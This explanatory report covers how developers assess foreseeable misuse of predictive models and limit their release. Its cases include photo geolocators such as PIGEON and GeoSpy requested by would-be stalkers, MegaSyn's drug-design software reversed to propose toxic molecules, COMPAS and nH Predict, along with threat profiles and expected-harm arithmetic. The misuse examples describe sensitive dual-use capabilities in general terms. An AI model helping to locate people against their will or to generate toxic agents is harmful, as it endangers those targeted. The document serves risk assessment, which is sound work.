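# Assessing Foreseeable Misuse of Predictive Models and Limiting Their Distribution

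## What foreseeable misuse is and what it means to distribute a model

A predictive model is a computer program, fitted to data, that outputs an estimate. The estimate may be a score, such as a patient's chance of returning to hospital within a month, or a class, such as "abusive" for an online comment. It may also be a location, the folded shape of a protein, or the next word of a sentence. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are predictive models that estimate next words, but many other predictive models are smaller tools that do a single job.

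Assessing foreseeable misuse means working out, before release, how other people could use a model to cause harm. Limiting distribution means deciding, based on that assessment, who may receive or run the model and in what form. Developers have to consider the two together because most of what they can do about misuse depends on keeping control of the model. A company that runs a face matcher on its own servers can cut off a customer it no longer trusts, but if it had posted the face matcher for anyone to download, it could only ask the customer to stop using it.

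### Purpose, dual use and misuse

*PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that estimates where a photograph was taken. Given a street panorama of four images, PIGEON placed 40.4% of its estimates within 25 kilometres of the correct location, and it ranked in the top 0.01% of players of GeoGuessr, an online game based on the same task. A related model, PIGEOTTO, works from a single ordinary photograph. An archivist could use it to label old prints, but a stalker could also use it to locate a stranger from a picture she posted from her balcony.

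This is dual use: the same capability serves beneficial and harmful ends, so every gain in accuracy helps both archivists and stalkers. The capability is no longer limited to specialised tools. *Not Where You Think* (2026) shows that general reasoning models can infer the location of ordinary images from what is visible in them, and it lists stalking and doxing (publishing private details, such as a home address) among the possible abuses.

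Dual use describes the model, but calling a use of it misuse also requires a baseline, usually the intended purpose, meaning the use for which the developer built and documented the model. The European Union's AI Act defines this term in law. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act already applies in part and takes full effect in 2028. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's definitions, a provider sets the intended purpose through its instructions for use, sales material and statements, and technical documentation. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is any use out of line with that purpose that could come about through "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or because the system interacts with other software, whether or not that software is AI. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 but left both definitions unchanged, as the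 updated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows.

The idea of foreseeable misuse comes from product safety. A ladder maker knows that people will stand on the top step, even if the label advises against it, and has to design for that. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, gives almost the same definition and refers to "readily predictable human behaviour" by all kinds of users, including children and the elderly. The European Commission's *Recital 65*, one of the explanatory notes that accompany the AI Act, repeats that phrase.

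The Act's definition has no condition about motive that would exclude crime from predictable behaviour. For medical equipment, ISS's *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a term entry published by the Serbian standards institute, includes a note that such misuse can be intentional or unintentional. The same reading suits predictive models. Their foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that a careful developer could expect from ordinary or malicious human behaviour.

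*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines misuse risk differently, as the risk that someone will deliberately misuse a model to cause harm. It excludes accidents and covers only models with at least tens of billions of parameters (adjustable numbers) and a wide range of uses, although, according to a footnote, people can also misuse many smaller, specialised models in harmful ways.

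The definition a team chooses affects which misuses it considers. Working from the NIST draft alone, a team with a hospital risk score would find that neither its model nor a hospital manager's careless use of the score was in scope. Working from the European wording, the team would have a longer list that included both careless and criminal misuse. The European wording is the better starting point, as long as the team treats the two kinds of misuse differently. A clear warning helps a careless user but does very little to stop a criminal, and might even suggest a misuse to him.

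### Malice, good intentions, accident and theft

Malicious use is the easiest kind of misuse to recognise. Graylark Technologies, a Boston firm, made a photo locator called GeoSpy for police and government agencies. PetaPixel's *GeoSpy is an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds* (2025) reported that anyone could try it for several months. Some members of the public asked for help stalking particular women, according to 404 Media's *The powerful AI tool that cops or stalkers can use*. The founder pushed back hard against these requests, and the firm closed public access after 404 Media contacted him for comment.

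Well-meaning people also use models outside their intended purpose. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, observed that the notion of an intended purpose fits poorly with general-purpose systems, which have no single job. In an example from the version of the article on CEELM, a legal news site, Microsoft forbids using its assistant Copilot to filter job applications, but someone in a company starts screening CVs with it anyway. That person wants to save time, but the good intention doesn't help the applicants whom Copilot ranks badly. Bertuzzi also reported that some providers were already excluding high-risk uses in their policies to reduce their exposure to regulation. Such a ban may shift legal responsibility, but the use is still foreseeable, and the ban is fair evidence that the provider expected it.

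A model can cause an accident without being misused. For example, a clinic might run a risk score only on the patients it was designed for, follow the manual, and send home a man whose illness the score missed. Better testing might have saved him, but a stricter list of approved customers would not have, since the clinic would have been on it.

An engineer who steals a trained model by copying it onto a memory stick on her last day at work has not yet harmed any member of the public, but she has made a decision about distribution that belonged to her employer. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's term "unauthorized access" covers both taking a model's code or weights without permission and getting past the security around a model that stays on its developer's servers.

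### What a model consists of

Distributing a model can mean handing over different parts of it. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, divides a model into code, training data and weights.

The code defines the model's structure and the procedure for fitting it. Someone with only the code can judge whether the design is new and sound, which may be all a journal's reviewers need, but cannot get a useful estimate from it. The training data are the examples the developer fits the model to. The weights are the numbers that the fitting procedure adjusts repeatedly until the model's estimates match those examples well enough. The code and weights together make up the trained model.

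Releasing a model's code and training data together is almost the same as releasing the model. As Carter and Butchello point out, a competent person who has both can repeat the training and produce a model that performs equally well, provided they can pay for the computing. Only a few organisations can afford to do this for a leading large language model. A laptop is enough for a risk score fitted to a table of hospital admissions, so the protection there has to come from keeping the table private.

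Haas and colleagues released PIGEON's code so that other academics could validate the work, but withheld the weights because of the dual-use risk. They trained PIGEOTTO on more than 4 million photos from Flickr and Wikipedia, starting from CLIP, an image model whose weights OpenAI had already made public. Another team could collect similar photos and, without the withheld weights, might still build a comparable model, though it would need more time and money.

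Anyone who has both a model's weights and its code can run the model privately, share copies, and fine-tune it (train it further on new examples to change what it does). They can also remove built-in safeguards such as watermarks or screening. Weights are usually the most expensive part of a model to produce, but they are very easy to copy because they are a file.

Withholding parts of a model can make it harder for outsiders to assess its risks. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) separates the components that help outsiders analyse a model's risks from those that help them replicate it, and finds that the two groups overlap. Training data belong to both, so a developer who withholds them to prevent copying also withholds them from auditors.

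### From internal use to open weights

Solaiman set out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, based on generative systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022. The same levels can be used for narrow tools. Much of the middle of the range is hosted access, in which people use a model on its developer's or a platform's servers without receiving the weights. They may use a web page or an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another.

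| Release level | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing, or an announcement with chosen samples | Everything | DeepMind's language model Gopher, as first announced |
| Hosted, through a website or app | Answers to single requests | Watch use, block users, change the model, switch it off | GeoSpy |
| Hosted, through an API | Answers to requests from their own programs, sometimes fine-tuning | The same, and cap the number of requests | OpenAI's GPT-3, as first released |
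| Gated download | Weights, after approval | Turn down new applicants | AlphaFold 3, for academic users |
| Open weights | Weights, for anyone | Stop offering the file | Meta's Llama 2 |
| Fully open | Weights, code, training data and documentation, for anyone | Stop offering the files | EleutherAI's GPT-Neo |

A model can be released at two levels at once. Google DeepMind lets anyone query a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, through an API, and offers the weights to people who can show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. A release level therefore describes both how much of the model is shared and how widely.

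Staged release, which Solaiman also counts as a level, is easier to understand as moving from one level to the next, with time at each step to look for harm. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019, in four sizes over nine months, while it and outside partners studied the effects. A leak can cut this process short. In 2022, Stability AI first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

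Gated downloads have a similar weakness. Researchers share files and passwords with colleagues, and the developer cannot see this. Solaiman still thinks gating is worthwhile, since it creates some barrier. That seems right for a tool whose misuse would be a nuisance, but gating is weak protection against disastrous misuse because one careless recipient is enough to let the tool spread.

Making the weights public is the largest step in the range of ways to distribute a model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the critical boundary there. Before that point, a developer can update safety filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down. Graylark could close GeoSpy to the public because it had let people use the model without giving them the weights. If it had released the weights, people could have kept running their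 own copies.

### What a developer gives up with open weights, and what others gain

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, identified five properties that distinguish models with open weights:

- broader access
- greater customisability
- the ability to adapt and run the model locally
- the developer's inability to rescind access
- the developer's inability to monitor or moderate use

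These properties were described for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build applications. But they follow from other people having a copy of the model file, so an openly released face matcher has them too. It may even have them in a stronger form, because many narrow tools run on an ordinary computer, while a large language model needs expensive hardware, which keeps some people from running it.

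The AI Act distinguishes between withdrawing a system, which means preventing any more of it from reaching the market, and recalling it, which means getting back or disabling what people already have. The developer of an open-weight model can manage something like a withdrawal by taking down the file and persuading hosting sites to do the same, but it cannot recall the model because it no longer controls access to existing copies. Those copies keep working, and Kapoor and colleagues note that their holders can keep sharing them directly with one another even if the developer objects.

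Monitoring fails because people run the model on their own or rented machines, and by default the developer sees none of their requests. Kapoor and colleagues allow a partial exception for companies that specialise in hosting models. These companies know which models they are running, and a developer may be able to arrange some oversight with them.

A model is also hard to correct once people have downloaded it. If the developer of a protein predictor finds after release that the model is good at something dangerous, it can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it, and anyone who wants the dangerous ability has reason to keep the old copy. Users can also remove the original safeguards by fine-tuning the model. Some developers sell fine-tuning of hosted models through an API, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that similar problems then arise.

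Open models also have real benefits. A hospital can run one on its own computers and never send a patient record to anyone else. A team working in a language that the developer neglected can adapt the model to it. Researchers, auditors and journalists can examine the model itself, including people from the groups that bear the harm, who have a record of noticing problems that developers missed. Scientists can repeat an experiment years later, which they often cannot do with hosted models because companies retire them. Some research needs a model without safety filters. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech that most closed models would have suppressed. They also note that these benefits have limits. For instance, tracing a bias to its origin requires the training data as well as the weights.

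As open language models have improved, the potential benefits and harms of releasing them have both grown. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. People will probably soon be able to download models that can do what closed models can do now, whether helpful or harmful.

### The decisions, in order

The U.S. AI Safety Institute lists seven objectives for developers, which run from identifying misuse risk to disclosing how they manage it, and it describes the work as iterative: a developer learns something and goes back a step. Publishing the weights is the one step from which there is no going back, so it matters what comes before it. A developer of any predictive model, large or small, has to:

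1. Write down the intended purpose and the expected users.
2. List the foreseeable misuses, careless and malicious.
3. Estimate how likely each misuse is and how much harm it would do.
4. Test whether the model can in fact do what the worst misuses require.
5. Choose a release level: which parts go out, and how widely.
6. Decide who qualifies for access, and on what proof.
7. Pick the means of enforcement, such as a licence, hosting or withheld parts, and secure the weights against theft.
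8. Check the plan against the law wherever the model will be available.
9. Settle in advance who will watch for misuse after release, and what finding would lead the developer to narrow access or end it.

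## Listing the ways a model could be misused

Suppose a small university team is planning a model that estimates where a photograph was taken. Archives and museums hold many prints without captions, and the team wants to help their staff label them. An archivist would upload a picture and get back a point on a map with a confidence score. Real photo locators have a public record that such a team could learn from.

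To list the foreseeable misuses, the team first forecasts what its model will be able to do. It then asks how someone could use those abilities for other purposes, writes a profile of each likely misuser, shows the profiles to people with first-hand experience of the harm, and sets a date to revise the list. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends making the list before training starts, when the model is easiest to change. A team that thinks of stalking by then can decide to train only on old photographs, which would suit archivists and probably make the model worse at recognising modern streets. After training, the team would have to retrain the model or find some other protection.

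### Learning from proxy models

A proxy model is a similar model already in use, whose record helps predict a new model's. Practice 1.1 of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft is to survey how often people misuse such models, how useful the models are for harmful tasks in the real world, and how well their safeguards work. The draft gives priority to proxies that many people have used and studied. The developer should write down which proxies it chose and how it expects its own model to differ from them.

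The photo team has several proxies that provide different kinds of evidence. PIGEON's published test results are a good guide to accuracy, but because its weights were withheld, it reveals little about what the public would do with such a model. GeoSpy is better evidence of that, because it was open to the public for months and received requests from would-be stalkers. A third proxy, general chatbots that can reason about images, shows how much location-finding is already available to someone who has never heard of a specialised tool.

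Less similar models can also help, especially weaker ones. If people already misuse a less capable model, the developer should give priority to measuring that risk in the new one. A lack of misuse is much weaker evidence that the new model is safe. For example, if nobody misused an older photo locator that could name only the country, a team whose model can identify the street would still have little reason to expect the same.

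A forecast based on older proxy models is less certain the more the new model differs from them and the less thoroughly they were tested. When an uncertain forecast includes a dangerous ability, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests measuring the model's abilities more often during development and planning for stronger protections. It also suggests letting outside experts experiment with unfinished versions, since they may find uses the developer did not think of.

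Records of how proxies were misused contain only the misuse that somebody noticed. A stalker who finds an address, for example, has no reason to tell anyone. A new kind of model may also have no close proxy, so its developer needs another way to identify misuses for the list.

### Changing one part of the intended purpose at a time

One way to list possible misuses is to take the statement of the model's intended purpose and change one part of it. The developer can ask what would happen if someone reversed the model's goal, used its output for a different decision, applied it to different subjects, or ran it on everyone instead of a few. This works especially well for narrow tools, because they have one stated purpose to vary. It is harder for general-purpose models because, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges, people can apply them in fields the developer never considered.

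#### Reversing the goal

Many models score candidates so that the user can avoid the bad ones. Anyone who can see the scores can also use them to look for the bad ones.

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, designs drugs for rare and communicable diseases. Its software, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules, and the company uses toxicity data to steer it away from those with dangerous side effects. In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to talk about how others might misuse such software. The researchers had spent decades using computers to improve health, but King's College London's *artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* quotes them as writing, "The thought had never previously struck us."

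Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes how the chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, had their company's drug discovery software look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours, on an ordinary desktop computer, it produced 40,000 substances, including known chemical weapons and many new molecules that it predicted to be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent. Urbina said the run was no different from the company's normal work. He and Ekins were uncomfortable with the result and stopped without narrowing down the list or testing any of the substances.

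Commentators disagree about how much danger this demonstrated. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. She thought regulation could be premature until someone showed that the technology readily helps people develop weapons. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable and added that the world already has enough chemical agents. But Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that producing so many candidates so easily could still help people make weapons faster.

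Sceptics rightly point out that a predicted toxicity is only a computer's estimate, and that nobody made any of these molecules, let alone turned one into a weapon. Those facts affect how likely and how severe the harm is, which the developer estimates at the next step, but the misuse still belongs on the list. The study is strong evidence that experts can overlook misuses when listing them, because experts in the field had missed one that was a small change away from their daily work, and they found it only because a conference organiser asked.

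Reversing a model's goal can also reveal a beneficial use. Reversing the photo model's goal produces a tool for finding pictures that don't give away a location. A journalist could use it to check a photograph of a source's home before publishing it. The team should record such uses too, since it will need to weigh the benefits of release against the harms.

#### Using the output for another decision

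COMPAS is a commercial score that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. It was meant to help corrections departments decide on treatment, supervision and parole. A Wisconsin judge referred to a high COMPAS score when he sentenced Eric Loomis to prison. Loomis appealed, partly because the company kept its method secret, so he could not challenge it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It held that judges may consider the score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports containing the score to carry warnings, including one that the developer had not designed COMPAS for sentencing.

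Using a score for a different decision changes how much harm a mistake does. If a score is too high when a prison is assigning treatment, someone gets more counselling than he needs, but the same mistake at sentencing may make him spend extra years in prison. The model's accuracy is the same in both cases, so a developer who looks only at accuracy will not see the problem.

A lawsuit over the tool nH Predict concerns a similar change. naviHealth, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, built the tool, which compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient will need (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the estimates to end payment for care. One plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealth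 paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

A spokesperson for Optum, a sister company of the insurer UnitedHealth, denied this. The spokesperson said that the tool only helps to tell families and care providers what care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow the terms of the patient's plan and the criteria of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

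The alleged use would cause harm even if the tool were accurate, because an estimate in the middle of the range for similar patients is too short for about half of them. Staff can still use such an estimate for planning, since they can adjust as the patient recovers, but using it as a limit on payment would cut off everyone who heals more slowly than average. Potter, a long-standing critic of the insurance industry, writes that naviHealth set a target in 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, they had little room to treat the estimate as a rough guide.

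The best-known figure in the case is a 90% "error rate" for nH Predict, which news stories and social media posts often cite. The plaintiffs base it on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, but they also say that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. So out of every 1,000 patients, about two appealed, and nearly all of those won. The people who appeal probably have stronger cases than the rest, so we can't tell from this figure how many of the other 998 should have won.

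No court has yet decided whether the tool determined coverage. The surviving claims, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its makers designed it to replace physicians' judgement, but not its source code. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the tool in 2019. The timing is consistent with the allegation, but other changes that came with naviHealth could also explain the increase.

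In its May *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the court gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of all affected patients, and expected the case to be ready for trial around December 2027. Those dates may change, since the *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to the complaint and required both sides to propose new deadlines.

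If the documents show that naviHealth built the tool to cut off care, "misuse" would hardly be the right word. Either way, a stricter list of approved customers would not have helped these patients, because the developer and the insurer belong to the same company. A developer that sells its models to others should ask who else makes decisions about the same people. An insurer, an employer or a landlord may want a score that a hospital or a prison commissioned.

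#### Changing the subjects

PIGEON locates images of public roads, and its successor PIGEOTTO locates any kind of photo people take, including photos of their own homes. Some members of the public tried to use GeoSpy, a tool for locating suspects in police investigations, to locate women who were not suspected of anything.

Face matching has a similar history. Clearview AI became known for selling face search to police, but *The New York Times* reported in 2020 that the company's investors and friends had also used it. One of them, a billionaire who owned a supermarket chain, saw his daughter on a date in a restaurant and used the tool to find out who the man was. The father seems to have meant no harm, but a jealous husband could have used the tool the same way, and the man in the restaurant had no say in being identified.

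A model can also be less accurate when it is used on new subjects. At the time of the *Loomis* ruling, nobody had finished checking COMPAS on people from Wisconsin, and the court ordered a warning about that too. A developer should therefore ask who could be harmed by the model's correct and incorrect predictions about new subjects. For example, a wrong estimate from the photo model could send an angry man to a stranger's door.

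#### Running the model on everyone

Some models that are harmless when an expert uses them on a few cases become harmful when someone runs them on a whole population. Suppose a face matcher wrongly matches one innocent person in 1,000. A detective who compares one suspect with one photograph will rarely be misled. But if the police scan 100,000 people at a demonstration to find five suspects in the crowd, they will get about 100 false matches. Even if the matcher also finds all five suspects, about 95% of its matches will be wrong.

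Large-scale use also removes the human attention that made the small-scale use acceptable. Potter describes a separate lawsuit against the insurer Cigna over a system called PxDx. The plaintiffs allege that it let doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second, which is too fast for a doctor to read a patient's file.

Asking about scale often helps a team identify a misuser with more money and staff than the ones it had already considered. An archivist using the photo model would upload one box of prints at a time, while a police force might upload every picture posted from a protest, including those from people who had taken care to leave out names and street signs.

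### Writing threat profiles

At this point the team has short answers, such as "someone could use it to find a private person", that are too vague to estimate or test. A threat profile is a more detailed written description of how someone might misuse the model and cause harm. Practice 1.2 of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft gives it four parts: the people who may misuse the model, the chain of tasks they have to complete, how much the model's abilities matter to each task, and the resulting harm.

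The chain of tasks is the most useful part, because a model usually helps with only some of it. Someone who wants to poison people needs a toxic molecule, but also materials, equipment and a way to reach the victims. Writing out the chain shows what the model would contribute and where other obstacles remain. The developer should keep chains for very dangerous misuses general and restrict who can read them, since a detailed version could serve as instructions.

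Developers are often vague about who might misuse their models. Zhang surveyed the published safety policies of twelve developers of leading AI models, as they stood in April 2026, for descriptions of people who might use a model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no one. Others used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. Magic, a coding company, was unusually specific. One of its profiles was a malicious person with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months to spend and a million dollars' worth of computing.

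To make such descriptions comparable, Zhang proposes rating each misuser on six attributes:

- technical sophistication, from typing requests into an existing tool to making breakthroughs in the field
- prior knowledge of the harmful subject
- organisational capacity, from one person to an institution of a hundred or more
- operational infrastructure, meaning the equipment and systems the misuser already has
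- money, from under $1,000 to over $10 million
- time, from less than a day to more than six months

The levels for most attributes come from existing theories and standards, such as models of how people acquire skills, but those for money and time come from data on real attacks. The bands for money draw on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Two of Zhang's examples show most clearly why it helps to rate the attributes separately. One is a radicalised microbiology researcher who works alone for months with little money, and the other is a group of five criminals with up to a million dollars who want results within a week. A policy might describe both as "moderately capable", but a test designed for one would miss what matters about the other, because the researcher would mainly want help with planning, while the criminals would want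 the knowledge the researcher already has.

Zhang designed the attributes for weapons and cyberattacks, so applying them to a photo locator is an extension. The photo team's first three profiles might look like this:

| | Stalker | Repressive police force | Burglar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | A former partner, acting alone, with under $1,000 and more than six months | A state agency with hundreds of staff, its own databases and years to spend | One or two people with little money who want results within a week |
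| Chain of tasks | Obtain a picture; find the place; confirm that she lives or works there; confront her | Collect pictures from a protest movement; find the places; connect them to names; make arrests | Choose a home; find its address; get in unseen; sell the goods |
| What the model adds | The place, which he may have no other way to learn | Speed, since it can process thousands of pictures without trained analysts | An address, though he could choose a house by walking past it |
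| Harm | Fear, injury or death; a victim who has to move again | Imprisonment or torture; other people afraid to speak | Lost property, and sometimes injury |
| Found by asking about | Changed subjects | Running it on everyone | Changed subjects |

All three users want a location from the model, but they don't depend on it equally. For a stalker whose victim has moved away, finding the location may be the only difficult step. The burglar has other ways to choose a house. The police force could probably find most of the locations by hand, but it would have to give up other work. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that one capability may need several profiles for this reason, and gives the example of a criminal organisation and a state that would make different uses of the same ability to find software flaws.

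The extension also shows what the six attributes leave out. The stalker is the weakest of the three by most of them, but he knows things a stranger wouldn't, such as where the victim's sister lives and what kind of work the victim looks for. This knowledge could let him narrow the model's rough estimate to an address. The team could record it under prior knowledge if that attribute covers knowledge of the victim as well as of the subject. The attributes also leave out legal power. A police force can demand records from a phone company and arrest people, and these powers may matter more than its budget. Motive isn't covered either, so the team has to add why each actor would misuse the model.

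### Asking people who know the harm

The photo team, a group of computer scientists, wrote the profiles above from news stories and common sense. The next step is to show the profiles to people who know more. Someone who works at a women's refuge might point out that a child or a new friend may post the picture instead of the victim, and that the refuge's address is secret, so locating one photograph could endanger everyone who lives there. An exiled journalist might add that police forces also look for people abroad so they can threaten their families at home. A detective who works on burglaries might say that burglars rarely plan this way, in which case the team could give the burglary entry less attention.

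The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, and the research institute Data & Society submitted joint comments on the first draft of the NIST guidelines. They said developers should consult social scientists, public health experts, advocacy groups and the people likely to be targeted, from the first plans through to monitoring after release. They argued that technical experts cannot foresee misuse by themselves, because it depends on people and circumstances as well as on what a model can do.

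CDT and Data & Society were especially concerned about harm to marginalised groups. The first draft excluded bias and discrimination from its scope, and they warned that this could lead developers to care less about misuse that falls mainly on such groups. They also argued that bias and discrimination are hard to separate from the misuse the draft did cover, such as sexual images made without consent, which disproportionately target women and LGBTQ+ people. A team that does not know this may design the wrong protection. For example, automatic filters for training data often remove images of LGBTQ+ people at a higher rate than others, so a filter meant to prevent abuse could harm some of the people most exposed to it.

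The narrower scope is easier to justify for NIST's guidance than for a developer's list. Other NIST documents deal with bias, and guidance that tries to cover every harm may be too long to use. But a developer releases a single model, which can harm people whichever document covers the harm. In the second draft, Practices 1.1 and 1.2 still mention experts, case studies and real data as sources, but not the people who are likely to be targets.

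Consulting outsiders takes time and may require the developer to reveal plans it would rather keep private. Outsiders may also overestimate what a model can do. A few long conversations are probably enough for a small team with a narrow tool. The team should pay the people it consults. It should ask them what already happens to the people they work with before showing them its own list, to avoid steering their answers.

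### How lists go wrong

Lists of misuses often fail because they include only spectacular harms. For leading AI models this is partly deliberate, since nearly all the safety policies that Zhang surveyed focus on mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks. A team building a model that works out where photos were taken might do the same and list only terrorists locating a military base. It could then show that bases are already on public maps, conclude that the model adds no risk, and release it without considering that someone might use it to find a former partner. Ordinary harms are easier to miss because each one affects few people, but they may be much more common.

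A form can also make it too easy to skip the list. At NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, authors attach a completed checklist to their papers. Item 11 covers whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models that "have a high risk for misuse", such as language models, image generators and datasets collected from the internet. Authors may answer "N/A", which means that the paper poses no such risk.

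"N/A" is often the right answer. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated rat that learns to walk. It answers "N/A" and explains in one sentence that its materials pose no foreseeable misuse risk, which is hard to dispute. But authors can give the same answer without having thought about misuse, and a reader cannot tell whether they did. The wording also starts from safeguards, so the item applies only once authors have decided that their model is high-risk. The MegaSyn team, by its own account, had never thought about misuse before the invitation, and might well have answered "N/A" in good faith. The examples make such an answer more likely, because none of them resembles a hospital score or a molecule generator.

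Item 10 of the same checklist is better for making a list. It covers harms that could arise when the technology is used as intended and works correctly, when it is used as intended but gives wrong results, and when someone misuses it. Authors who answer "N/A" are supposed to explain why their work has no impact on society. A developer adapting item 11 for its own use could allow "not applicable" only after someone has written an answer to each question about changed goals, decisions, subjects and scale. Writing those answers for the rat simulation would take a few minutes.

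### Setting a date to revise the list

A list made before training is partly guesswork, and it goes out of date. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that developers document the profiles, how they chose them and why they think the coverage is adequate, and how they plan to add new ones. A busy team is most likely to skip the account of coverage, but that account lets a newcomer see, for instance, that nobody consulted a refuge.

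Fixed dates for revising the list matter because no single event may seem important enough to reopen it. The photo team could schedule one revision for when training ends and it knows what the model can do, another just before release, and regular ones after that. Some events should trigger a revision immediately, such as a news report that someone has misused a proxy model, a large gain in accuracy, or a request for access from a new kind of customer. If a property insurer asked to use the photo model to check claims, the team would have to revisit the question about changed decisions.

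The team should also keep the entries it rejects, along with its reasons. It might reject the burglar entry because walking past a house is easier than finding a photograph of one. That reason would no longer hold if someone built a program that searched social media for pictures of expensive homes and sent them to the model.

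## Estimating how likely and how harmful each misuse is

The photo team has profiles of a stalker, a repressive police force and a burglar, but it can't put the same effort into guarding against each. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends in Practice 1.3 of its draft that teams estimate how likely the harm in each profile is and how bad it would be. A team can use these estimates to help decide where to focus its effort and, later, how to release the model.

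### The basic calculation

For most misuses, the estimate is the product of three numbers:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Attempts are the number of times people try the misuse in a given period, usually a year. The chance of success is the share of those attempts that lead to harm. Harm per success can be in any unit that suits the misuse, such as deaths, dollars or people located. The product of these three numbers, the expected harm, is a long-run average, so 0.1 deaths a year means roughly one death every ten years.

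*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula but splits attempts into the number of people who try and how often each one tries. A model can raise either number, since it may draw in people who lacked the skill before and may let experienced criminals work faster.

Most misuses also happen without the new model. Marginal risk is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people a year try to find someone against that person's will, and that 10% succeed with existing tools, such as search engines and social media, while 30% would succeed with the photo model. The model would then lead to 100 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 20 more people being found each year.

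If the team said only that its model triples the success rate, readers would not know how many more attempts would succeed, because the claim would be just as true if only ten people a year were trying. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

When every task in the threat profile is necessary, the team can estimate the overall chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each task, given that the earlier ones succeeded. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does this for cyberattacks. In the invented example, 80% of stalkers might obtain a usable picture, 50% of those might find the place with the model, and 75% of those might confirm that the victim lives there.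 The overall chance is then 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.30, or 30%. Without the model, the chance of finding the place might be about 17%, which gives 10% overall. Even a perfect photo locator would raise the overall chance only to 60%, because some stalkers would never get a picture and others could not confirm the address.

Splitting the chain into ever smaller tasks doesn't always improve the estimate. Murray and colleagues warn that it can leave out routes an expert would have considered when judging the whole. For example, a detective estimating a stalker's overall chances will remember that the stalker could ask the victim's sister, but may overlook this when estimating only how often the stalker gets a usable picture.

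### Which number matters most

The team can halve and double each of its invented inputs to see how much the answer changes.

| Input | Starting value | Extra people found a year if halved | Extra people found a year if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 10 | 40 |
| Success with the model | 30% | 5 | 50 |
| Success without the model | 10% | 25 | 10 |

The number of attempts is the input most worth researching, because nobody counts the people who try to find someone who doesn't want to be found. If the true number of attempts could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000, the model could lead to anywhere from 2 to 200 more people being found each year. The success rate with the model has the largest effect on the estimate, but the team can measure it fairly well by testing.

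When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change a ransomware attack, the experts' answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than for probabilities. This may be partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%, while these quantities have no fixed upper limit. Across nine types of attack, no single factor explained most of the added risk.

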